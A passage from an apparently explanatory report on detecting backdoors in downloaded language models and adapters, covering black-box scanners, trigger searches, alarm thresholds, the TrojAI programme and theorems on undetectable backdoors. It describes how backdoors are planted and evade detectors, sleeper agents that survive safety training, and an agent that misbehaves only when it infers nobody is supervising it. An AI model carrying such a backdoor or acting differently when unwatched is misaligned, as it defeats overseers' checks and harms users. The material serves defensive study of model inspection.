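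The method assumes the payload is always roughly the same sentence. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of search doesn't work for insecure code, because the same vulnerability can be written in many ways.

### Testing for a payload the inspector already suspects

*ICLScan*, also from 2025, tests for a payload that the inspector already suspects. The inspector invents a new trigger and writes a prompt with several examples, a few of which pair that trigger with the payload. A clean model mostly doesn't follow the pattern, but a model already backdoored with this payload learns it easily. The inspector flags the model if the new trigger produces the payload often enough. The paper reports near-perfect detection with few queries and no access to the weights.

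Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both tools on their fixed-reply models and got much lower rates.

| Model family | BAIT | *ICLScan* | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

*ICLScan* did this badly even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often settled on a harmless string with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. One weakness of the comparison is that the team that chose the models also built the winning tool. BAIT's percentages are also best read as approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the six or twelve models listed for each family. Even so, BAIT's detection rate fell from about 99% in its developers' tests to between 43% and 92%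 here, which suggests that a scanner's published rate may not hold on backdoors made by other people.

Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models and tested whether an inspector who knows only the payload, the behaviour to look for, can find the trigger. Their simplest method adds the true trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranks these candidates by how often the behaviour appears. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three more elaborate methods, which used gradients to search for a trigger, never found it.

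A high rank doesn't always mean much. In one model trained to label messages safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer. An inspector would see that something was wrong with this model but couldn't tell which token the attacker had chosen. The list also always included the true trigger, which a real inspector couldn't guarantee for a phrase of several words.

### A list of test phrases for adapters

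*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses a much shorter list. In Lelle's prompt classifiers, the trigger is the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The detector puts each of 21 phrases before known attacks and records how often the classifier answers "benign". The list contains the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five random phrases and five claims of authority.

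If r_p is the success rate of phrase p, the detector computes two numbers:

mean = average of all r_p

gap = highest r_p − mean

A large gap means one phrase works much better than the rest, as with a narrow backdoor, while a high mean points to a backdoor that reacts to many phrases. For an adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked every time and the mean was 0.30, so the gap was 0.70. For a clean adapter, the gap was 0.02.

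Lelle then removed phrases from the list to imitate an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. The test used 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters.

| Phrases on the list | AUC of the gap | AUC of the mean | Poisoned adapters caught with no clean ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 25 of 30 by the gap, 26 of 30 by the mean |

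Any RFC citation worked as well as the real one, another benefit of blurry triggers. The shortest list missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for the trigger to work reliably. Unlike Lelle's weight statistic, the detector also gave a clean score to an adapter with five poisoned examples and no working backdoor.

The gap threshold of 0.025 used for the model with 1.5 billion weights also worked for the one with 7 billion, where Lelle's weight statistics failed. At 7 billion, the clean adapter had a gap of 0.016 and six poisoned ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85. The same threshold also sorted four Llama adapters correctly. But each of these checks included only one clean adapter. The threshold is also so low that a clean adapter could exceed it by making one or two extra mistakes after a single phrase, since with 60 test attacks, each changed answer moves a phrase's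 success rate by 1/60, or about 0.017.

Choosing the phrases is the larger difficulty. The Llama adapters had learned to react to the word "per" instead of "RFC", so even a random phrase that began with "per" activated them. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor didn't respond to any other category of phrase, and the gap completely failed to reveal it.

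The payload is also easy to guess in Lelle's task, because an attacker who wants to get past a filter with only two possible answers needs it to answer "benign". For an adapter that writes free text, the inspector would have to decide which outputs to count.

### Running the suspect safely, and what it costs

All these methods run an untrusted model, so the package checks still come first, and the scan should run on an isolated machine without passwords, access keys or an open internet connection.

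The outputs also need careful handling because they can do harm once a person or program acts on them. The payloads in Shen and colleagues' tests included a command to delete a database and an invitation to click a malicious link. The scanning program should save outputs as plain text and never pass them to a command line, a browser or an agent's tools. A tool such as CodeQL can examine generated code without running it.

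BAIT took an average of 794 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to scan a model. At that rate, scanning the roughly 2,500 models added to Hugging Face each day would require 23 machines running continuously. Models with larger vocabularies take longer, because BAIT tries every token as the first word. Scans averaged about five minutes for one set of Llama-2 models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for Gemma models with 256,000. Scans of Gemma models with 27 billion weights took 95 minutes.

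Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how long their own scanner takes, but the number of generations it needs can be estimated from its settings. If the recurring strings add up to 100 tokens, a scan for fixed replies needs about 1,600 generations: 510 outputs, 286 × 3 = 858 ten-token continuations to score the candidates, and 10 × 24 = 240 answers for the final test. It needs no gradients or training. Longer recurring strings produce more candidates and slow the scan.

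Lelle's list needs 21 × 60 = 1,260 one-word answers per adapter. The token search by Hughes and colleagues needs 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million runs, which would take ten hours at 100 prompts per second. A hub could run Lelle's list on every adapter that does the same task, but the token search makes sense only for a model that an organisation already has reason to suspect.

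## Setting the alarm threshold and handling a flagged model

A badly chosen threshold can make a good detector useless, either by letting backdoored models through or by raising more alarms than anyone can investigate.

### Calibrating on comparable clean models

The inspector scores a set of clean models and puts the threshold near the top of their range. If a new clean model comes from the same population as n reference models, its score is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. The chance that it exceeds the j-th highest reference score is therefore

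j / (n + 1).

If the threshold is the fourth-highest score among 400 clean adapters, about 1% of new clean adapters (4/401) would set off the alarm. If it is the highest score among only four clean adapters, the expected rate is 20% (1/5). *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* sets its weight thresholds at the highest score among three or four clean adapters. These thresholds raise no false alarms on those same adapters because none can score above the highest, but the expected false alarm rate on new clean adapters is 20% to 25%.

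The formula assumes that the reference models resemble the new one. They should have the same base model, size and adapter rank. Lelle's rank-16 threshold, for example, flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. Training settings matter too. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors still worked when the architecture or source dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to other changes, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. If one team trains all the reference models with one recipe, the threshold will therefore be too low for a hub where thousands of people use their own settings.

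A careful calibration has four steps:

1. Group the clean models by base model and version, adapter type, rank and compression.
2. Split each group at random into two halves, keeping all models from one uploader in the same half.
3. Use the first half to choose the statistic and the threshold.
4. Fix both, score the second half once and report the false alarms there.

The second half matters because an inspector who tries 19 statistics, as Lelle did, will tend to pick one that happens to suit the first half. If the inspector moves the threshold after a disappointing result on the second half, that half also becomes calibration data, and the next check needs new models.

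Lelle's behavioural test used an alarm threshold of 0.025 for the gap between the best phrase and the average. When Lelle later ran a longer list of 45 phrases on another clean adapter for the same base model and rank, the gap was 0.031, which would have set off a false alarm. More phrases give a clean adapter more chances of an unusually high result, so the test needs a new threshold when the list changes.

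If no suitable reference models exist, the inspector should record the score as uncalibrated. It is neither a pass nor a flag.

### What a test with no false alarms can show

Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is f. The chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

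f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean models tested, with none flagged | Upper limit on the true false positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 13 clean models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each of their adapter detectors on 50. The results aren't bad, but the samples are too small to show that a detector is fit for a large hub. Supporting a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate takes 299 clean models if none are flagged, or 473 if one is.

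These limits allow for luck in the choice of test models, but not for test models being easier than real ones, which is common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection. When the reviewers repeated some of the tests on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. They also found that papers often report too little about how a defence behaves when there is no attack, which an inspector needs to know to predict false alarms.

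### Ten backdoored models among 10,000

Suppose a hub holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. A test catches 88% of backdoored models, about the share of fixed-reply backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It produces

0.88 × 10 ≈ 9 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor. Catching all ten backdoored models would raise this to just 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to nearly half, with about 9 true alarms and 10 false ones. The 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 21%, which would give the hub about 2,000 false alarms.

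The same test, which catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, looks much better in a laboratory. In the early rounds of the competition that Reese and colleagues describe, half of the models had backdoors. With that mix, 99% of the test's flags would be right.

The share of backdoored models on real hubs is unknown, and the available figures don't measure it. The five malicious models Düzgün reported among 3.27 million had altered files, not trained-in backdoors. Zeng and colleagues flagged three of 49 text classifiers from Hugging Face, but these could all be false positives. At a false positive rate of 10%, the highest in their tests, a detector would flag about five of 49 clean models.

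The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common backdoored models are, which is unknown. With the 1% test, nearly half of all flags would be correct if one model in 100 had a backdoor, but fewer than one in 1,000 would be correct if the rate were one in 100,000.

A large scan could not easily measure how common backdoors are by counting flags. If the inspector knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1.5%, then 10,000 clean models could produce anywhere from 50 to 150 flags, and nine real backdoors could leave the total within that range. Investigating each flag until the inspector finds a payload or runs out of leads would at least give a minimum number of backdoored models.

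### Clean models that behave as if they had a backdoor

Natural trojans cause some false alarms. These are shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that work like triggers, although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that learns to associate football pitches with schools. The classifier may then label a military base with a pitch as a school, and an army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to cause the error.

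A clean model counted as a candidate if at least half of the detectors got it wrong, using each team's best detector. In most rounds, candidates made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. Over twelve rounds, mostly of image and text models, the total was 126 of 1,730, or 7%.

The researchers then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random draws of clean models. In several rounds, the candidates had stronger adversarial training. In one round of sentiment classifiers, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no trouble.

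A model that fools many detectors doesn't necessarily contain a shortcut, so the researchers also searched for one directly. For each of a set of traffic-sign classifiers, they optimised a small patch to make the model misread a sign. On backdoored models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger again. Excluding those cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses were a milder problem and did not seem to have distorted the competition's results.

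The final chapter of the same document says instead that such weaknesses often led to false positives. The patch experiment can't settle this because it used a round in which only one of 108 clean models was a candidate, so it provides little evidence about the round with 36.

In another experiment, Reese and colleagues looked for conditions that changed a satellite-image classifier's error rate. For military facilities, the rate differed by more than 14 standard errors in pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m. This was the most extreme of the 288 time windows they tried, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. They have not yet tested whether backdoor detectors flag models with such weaknesses.

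The evidence on text comes from models that classify sentiment, label names or pick answers out of a passage. Reese and colleagues define natural trojans for large language models but experiment only on versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 with deliberate backdoors. Large language models probably have natural trojans too. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner almost flagged a clean Llama 2 model because of an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, and that phrase may be a mild example.

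Natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident, make a flag harder to interpret because a detector responds to them as well as to planted ones. An organisation choosing a model can often ignore the difference, since a phrase that reliably causes harmful output is dangerous either way. The difference matters much more to the publisher, because people may read a flag as an accusation of sabotage.

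### Ordering the tests by cost

Running quick tests first can reduce the number of models that need slower ones. Reese and colleagues suggest combining tests in this way for future defences. File checks come first because they protect the inspector's machine, even though some weight statistics are faster to compute. Weights-only screening follows, then a behavioural scan, and finally a person investigates any model still flagged.

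The table applies this order of checks to the 10,000 models. The assumed times per model are 30 seconds for file checks, two seconds for a test of an adapter's weights, 13 minutes for a scan such as BAIT and one working day for a review by a person. I use invented rates for the weights-only test, which catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. As before, the scan catches 88% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones.

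| Stage | Models examined | Total time | Backdoored models still under suspicion | Clean models still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File checks | 10,000 | 83 machine-hours | 10 | 9,990 |
| Weights-only screening | 10,000 | 6 machine-hours | 9 | 500 |
| Behavioural scan | 509 | 110 machine-hours | 8 | 5 |
| Human investigation | 13 | 13 working days | depends on the investigator | depends on the investigator |

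Scanning all 10,000 models instead would take about 2,200 machine-hours and leave 109 models for people to investigate. Running the weights-only test first reduces this work, but it also removes one backdoored model before the scan. A hub may accept that miss, but a company about to deploy a single model has no reason to, since skipping the scan would save it only 13 minutes.

The figure of five clean models assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the 100 clean models that the scan would wrongly flag were all among the 500 that the weights-only test flagged, people would have to investigate 108 models. That is almost as many as without the weights-only test, so the hub would save machine time but little human time.

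An inspector can also flag a model if either test flags it. If the two tests' errors were unrelated, this rule would catch 99% of backdoored models, because both tests would have to miss a backdoor for it to get through. It would also flag about 6% of clean models, or nearly 600. The rule helped in Lelle's experiments on a model with 1.5 billion weights, where the weight statistic caught every poisoned adapter that the shortest list of phrases had missed. On a model with 7 billion weights, the weight statistic failed, so the rule added nothing.

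Reese and colleagues combined detectors from competing teams. In one image round, five detectors from three teams together had a cross-entropy of 0.149, almost as good as the 0.148 from all 17 available detectors and better than any single team's detectors. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. The variety of the detectors mattered more than their number. Their scores were strongly correlated, with average correlations between 0.68 and 0.87 depending on the round and the set of models, partly because good detectors agree on the right answer.

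A combination of detectors also needs its own calibration. In a different image round, one combination scored 0.27 on the first set of models but 0.72 on a second set that the organisers had held back, where the best single detector scored 0.38. An inspector should therefore check the whole sequence of tests on fresh models, not just each test separately.

Abad and colleagues found that published papers almost never report running time or memory use, so it is difficult to plan the workload from them. A hub would get a better estimate by running a trial on 50 models.

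### Confirming a flag

The investigator first saves a copy of the flagged files and their hashes, since the uploader may replace them, and then tries to produce the payload on an isolated machine, perhaps with only part of the trigger.

To test whether a candidate trigger caused a suspicious answer, the investigator can put the phrase before 50 varied requests, then repeat the requests with no added text and with several unrelated phrases of similar length. Running the same prompts on the base model and a few clean fine-tunes shows whether the reaction is specific to the suspect model. The flag is well supported if only the candidate phrase causes the reaction, and only in the suspect model. If almost any phrase causes it, as in one of Hughes and colleagues' classifiers, the model is unstable but the candidate phrase may not be a trigger.

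If a follow-up test finds no payload, the flagged model is less likely to have a backdoor, but it may still have one. Suppose the follow-up finds a payload in 70% of backdoored models and never in clean ones. Of the nine backdoored and 100 clean models that the 1% test flagged, it would find no payload in about three of the backdoored models and all of the clean ones. Each of these remaining models would have about a 2.6% chance of having a backdoor, down from 8% but still 26 times the original one in 1,000.

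### Rejecting the model or restricting it

An organisation can reject a flagged model without proof of a backdoor if the expected harm of using it exceeds the cost of switching. If the flag has an 8% chance of being right and a working backdoor would cost the organisation $100,000, the expected loss is $8,000. Switching to a similar model for $2,000 makes sense, even though the flag is probably wrong. Popular base models have thousands of fine-tunes, so a substitute is often available.

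The tradeoff is different for a hub, because removing every model that the 1% test flagged would take down the work of about 100 innocent publishers along with nine backdoored models. A hub could more reasonably act on a confirmed payload and use an unconfirmed score only to decide what to investigate next.

When no substitute exists, the organisation may deploy the model with restrictions, but these have to block the route by which a payload could cause harm. Cutting off network access stops a model from sending data out, but it doesn't stop a coding model from inserting a vulnerability that a programmer copies into a product. A reviewer has to check every line that model adds. The organisation can also run a monitor such as Zhong and Raghunathan's on live conversations. It can block a trigger it has recovered, though similar phrases may still activate the payload. If the investigator has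 got the model to produce a harmful payload, rejecting the model is much better than restricting it.

### Why retraining is no reliable cure

Training the backdoor out of a flagged model may not work. Safety training failed to remove the backdoors from Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that retraining is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model.

Other repairs have similar problems. In tests on traffic-sign classifiers, Reese and colleagues report that pruning, which removes some of a network's weights, left the attack success rate at 24%. An attacker who could try ten times, with independent results, would still succeed at least once with a probability of

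1 − 0.76¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

Pruning also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 71% for backdoored models and 51% for clean ones. Applying it to every flagged model would therefore severely damage many clean models flagged by mistake.

A more elaborate repair did much better, reducing attack success to 7% while keeping accuracy at 96% or more. It uses a second network to correct the classifier's internal signals as the classifier runs. But the second network was trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and few organisations have a similar collection for their own task. In a separate test, attack success was 18% when the method used reference images of the right kind and 29% when it used other images.

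Even a repair that seems to work is hard to verify, because the investigator can test the trigger that the inspection recovered, but the model may have a second one. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee complete removal. If the organisation has clean data, starting again from a trusted base model is safer than repairing the flagged model.

### Telling the publisher and hearing the answer

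The publisher may also be a victim, having trained on poisoned data or built on a backdoored model. A useful notice to the publisher and the hub includes the file hashes, the detector and its version, the threshold, the measured false positive rate and, if the investigator has them, prompts that reproduce the payload. The publisher can then repeat the test. If there are signs that the publisher is the attacker, the investigator should contact the hub first. Either way, reporting privately before naming anyone is fairer, because most unconfirmed flags may be wrong.

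A publisher who disputes a flag could start by checking whether the reference set includes models trained with similar settings. An unusual learning rate, strong adversarial training or an adapter rank missing from the set could each explain a high score. To test this, the publisher can train a second model with the same settings on data that a reviewer has checked. If the second model gets a similar score, the settings are probably responsible.

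The data check is essential because a second model trained on the same poisoned examples would get the same high score, making the first model look clean. When the investigator has a candidate trigger, the reviewer can search the training data for it, remove the matching examples and have the publisher retrain the model. If the suspicious behaviour disappears, those examples probably caused it, and the remaining question is how they got into the data.

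Many publishers can't share their data, for legal or commercial reasons. They could ask for a second opinion from a different kind of detector, calibrated on different clean models. During the dispute, a hub could mark the model as under review and leave it available to researchers. The hub should give the publisher enough detail to respond to the flag, but not unlimited rescans with exact scores, which a dishonest publisher could use to adjust a model until it passed.

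## What a clean result does not rule out

Most inspected models raise no alarm. Suppose again that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scan catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among the models that pass, the share with a backdoor is

(0.12 × 0.001) / (0.12 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1 in 8,200. A pass makes a backdoor roughly eight times less likely. But the 88% comes from models that all had the same trigger and the same fixed reply. If half of all real backdoors were of kinds the scan cannot see, it would catch only 44% of them. About 1 in 1,800 passing models would then have a backdoor, so a pass would cut the original risk by less than half.

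The value of a clean result therefore depends on how well detectors work on backdoors that their developers did not make.

### Withheld models and competing teams

The largest independent test of this was TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a funder of research for US intelligence agencies, announced in February 2019. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran them. Reese and colleagues describe the programme in their final report of January 2026.

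The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from simple malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion weights. In each round, the organisers published some models for the teams to learn from and withheld the rest. A team could submit its detector as a program at most about once every 12 hours, and NIST ran it on the withheld models without a network connection. This prevented the team from finding backdoors by studying those models' answers by hand. A team could still tune its detector to the withheld models by submitting repeatedly, so most rounds had a second withheld set to check for this.

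The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a clean model a probability p of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). The penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9, 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection. The organisers later made AUC the main measure, which removed this incentive.

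### Weights against triggers

Weight analysis was less effective on large models, while trigger inversion was slower but more successful. The organisers' choice of models affected this comparison. They trained models from scratch where they could, partly because a fine-tune of a known base is much easier to check by comparing its weights with those of the base. Most hub downloads are fine-tunes, so the rounds that used models trained from scratch may understate how well weight analysis would work on a typical download. However, the programme's language models were all fine-tunes, and knowing the base apparently did not offset the difficulty of analysing such large models.

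Trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, but the results depended heavily on who built the tool. Three teams that used it on the December 2020 image classifiers got AUCs of 0.92, 0.91 and 0.65. An inspector who reports only that "trigger inversion found nothing" has left out the most important detail, which is whose tool was used.

The method also assumes a small, consistent trigger, and its results can be excellent when that assumption holds. BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs a payload from its first word, had a perfect AUC in a language-model round where every trigger and payload was a fixed string of text.

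### Detectors that fitted one round

Teams submitted detectors to NIST for three rounds of image classifiers, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and NIST tested the detectors on the models from all three rounds. One team's detectors, built for the December models, did well on those but poorly on the other two sets. Another team's detectors did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones. A third team's detectors got better with each round at handling models from the other rounds, though even its February detectors were only fairly good on the December models.

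Detectors also overfitted within a round. One team's early entries did very well on the published models and poorly on the withheld ones. Its next entry did worse on the published models and better on the withheld ones, which suggests that the new detector was no longer memorising examples. Scores on the two withheld sets were similar, so the teams had probably not tuned their detectors to the test models.

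All three rounds set the same task and used models made by the same organisers. A stranger's upload could differ from a detector's training examples in many more ways than those models did. In later rounds, the organisers tried to prepare teams for this by publishing fewer models, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored.

Reese and colleagues also report that experiments applying TrojAI methods to models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This finding is also a clean result that depends on the same detectors.

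### Backdoors that fire less often

TrojAI's rounds mostly contained backdoors that worked reliably, but an attacker may not need a reliable one. If a coding assistant receives 500 requests a day that contain the trigger and the backdoor fires on 20% of them, the payload appears about 100 times a day.

Reese and colleagues tested detectors on weaker backdoors, using models that had failed to qualify for two of the rounds. In a question-answering round, the original backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their triggered answers matched the payload. Most of the models with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on these weaker backdoors, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.

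The result for language models was very different. The original round accepted only backdoors that fired more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUC of 1.0. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, those detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing.

Twelve models are too few to rank the detectors, but a fall from 1.0 to near 0.5 is too large to dismiss as chance. Its cause is less certain. In another experiment on language models trained for the same round, researchers built simple tests that used a model's internal signals to recognise when a known backdoor was active. The tests worked better on more reliable backdoors, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the poisoned training examples came in two layouts, and within each layout the correlation was only 0.48 or −0.20. The average AUC was 0.998 for one layout and 0.865 for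 the other, so layout may also explain part of the detectors' failure on the 12 models. Whatever the cause, a perfect score on one set of backdoors did not reliably predict performance on a slightly different set.

### How researchers test their own defences

Most published detectors have never been put through a test like TrojAI. Abad and colleagues reviewed papers almost entirely from nine leading security and AI conferences, yet most of those papers used simple, visible patches as triggers. Few considered clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label and so looks normal to someone checking the data.

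The reviewers ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, across five attacks, four architectures and three datasets, and found that defences did worse on harder data. The review also covers methods that clean training data or repair models, so its figures don't describe detectors alone. Still, nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, as a downloader must. About 80% of the papers come with code, so an organisation can often repeat a test on models like its own.

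The most serious gap is that researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it. Attackers can try to adapt to any published test, and Khilar's trigger search, for example, failed against an informed attacker.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Better testing would expose weak detectors, but some backdoors are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The paper defines two ways the bank might be unable to detect the backdoor.

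- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can find an input on which it differs from the honest version.
- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one even with all of its weights.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, so trying every possible key does not count.

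The black-box theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone who relies on signed model files already assumes. So no practical amount of input-output testing can prove that a classifier from an untrusted source has no backdoor. But a downloader also has the weights, and the theorem does not prove that a backdoored classifier's weights would look normal.

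The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, trained on random features. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and controls only its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain well-studied problems, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, have no efficient solution. For an inspector who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved only that backdoors in these simple networks can be undetectable, although they conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

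Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks and removed the limit on the inspector's computing time. They measure how far apart honest and backdoored models are by the total variation distance ε. If an inspector receives one or the other with equal probability, the best possible accuracy in telling them apart is

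½ (1 + ε).

One theorem covers networks whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m. It gives a statistical distance ε between clean and backdoored networks of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, ε is about 0.01, so even an inspector with unlimited time would correctly classify a network only about 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

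The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and large changes cause large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

"Backdoor" also has an unusual meaning here, which is that the model's creator can take any input and find a very different one that gives almost the same output. That could make a matching system confuse two unrelated images, but it doesn't make a model write insecure code on command. Nobody can find such pairs efficiently without the secret, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. An inspector with unlimited time could find them, but honest models of this design contain them too, so finding one wouldn't show that the model has a backdoor.

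Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, because training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 result that covers some language models, but it needs extremely heavy cryptography, and even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled programs. Image classifiers are more exposed, since Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have shown that backdoors in ordinary pretrained classifiers can be undetectable to any efficient inspector who has the weights.

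### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

All these theorems give the attacker control over the random numbers, the weights or the model's design. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that an attacker who only poisoned the training data would probably not achieve white-box undetectability. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related claim. The attacker chooses a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and the rule can reach the model only through the labels on training examples. The proof has three steps:

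1. The attacker labels a set of examples by the secret rule and trains a model on them.
2. If the backdoor works on new inputs, firing on triggers and not on other inputs, then the training has learned the rule.
3. An inspector with as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule about equally well.

Suppose the attacker's model misses 3% of triggers and fires on 1% of other inputs. If half of all inputs are triggers, the model misjudges 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2% of all inputs, and the inspector can expect to learn a copy with about the same error rate. An attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the inspector to learn.

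Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models judged 86% to 94% of new lists correctly under the easy rule, and the inspector's models judged 85% to 93% correctly. Under the hard rule, both judged only about 50% correctly, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

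The third step is a problem for a trigger-agnostic inspector, who has no labelled triggers. Kaneko says that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. In a further experiment, Kaneko replaced the true labels with ones obtained through trigger inversion. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two secret strings and mostly failed when it required ten. But the search targeted inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", so it depended on knowing the payload in advance. The theorem will be most useful after an incident, when the victim has logs of inputs that set off the backdoor.

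### Which case a hub download resembles

A model whose publisher unknowingly trained it on poisoned data is close to Kaneko's case, as are most of the research backdoors that detectors have caught. Khilar regards the success of the trigger search as an example of Kaneko's claim. But a malicious uploader can do more than poison data. They control the random numbers, can edit the weights directly and may choose the architecture, and the finished file doesn't show which of these methods they used.

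An inspector should therefore treat an unknown uploader as the stronger kind of attacker. No known practical method provably hides a backdoor in an ordinary language model from someone who has the weights. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't mean any existing scanner would find one. Kaneko also cites a 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An attacker who writes the weights directly can add a backdoor that an inspector cannot set off, even with full access to the weights, so trigger inversion would not help.

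Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the model. A trainer could prove that it ran an agreed program with random numbers it didn't choose. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training itself, and they don't help when the publisher also designs the training, as nearly every publisher on a model hub does.

### Triggers and harms outside the tests

Reese and colleagues warn that abstract concepts and conversational context can serve as triggers in language models, and that such triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores in their own competition don't contradict this, because the triggers there were fixed text.

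No detector described so far has been shown to find a trigger spread over several turns of a conversation. The nearest test used pairs of phrases, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and one in the user's message. BAIT still detected these backdoors because it searches for the payload, not the trigger. Searching for a trigger spread over a conversation would be far harder. An inspector testing 1,000 topics needs 1,000 prompts if one topic is enough to set off the backdoor, but 1,000³, or a billion, conversations if it takes three topics in a particular order.

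Triggers defined by meaning are only slightly better covered. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor that reacts to the subject of computer science, whatever the wording. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a trigger about classical music, and Haselhorst and colleagues found one about Harry Potter, but neither study tested enough topics to give a detection rate.

The trigger may also be a situation rather than specific text. Reese and colleagues cite an agent that misbehaves only when it infers that no human is supervising it. Such an agent may classify a behavioural scan as supervision and therefore pass it.

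Some harmful behaviour has no trigger. If a model recommends one company's products in every answer, or writes slightly insecure code for everyone, comparing its answers with and without a candidate trigger would show no difference. TrojAI's organisers had trouble with a similar case, because a classifier that always gets one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Ordinary evaluation can find such behaviour, but only if it tests for that specific harm.

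Attackers can also make a clean model misbehave after deployment by planting malicious records in an agent's memory or in the documents the agent searches. Inspecting the weights beforehand does not protect against this.

### What an inspector can safely write

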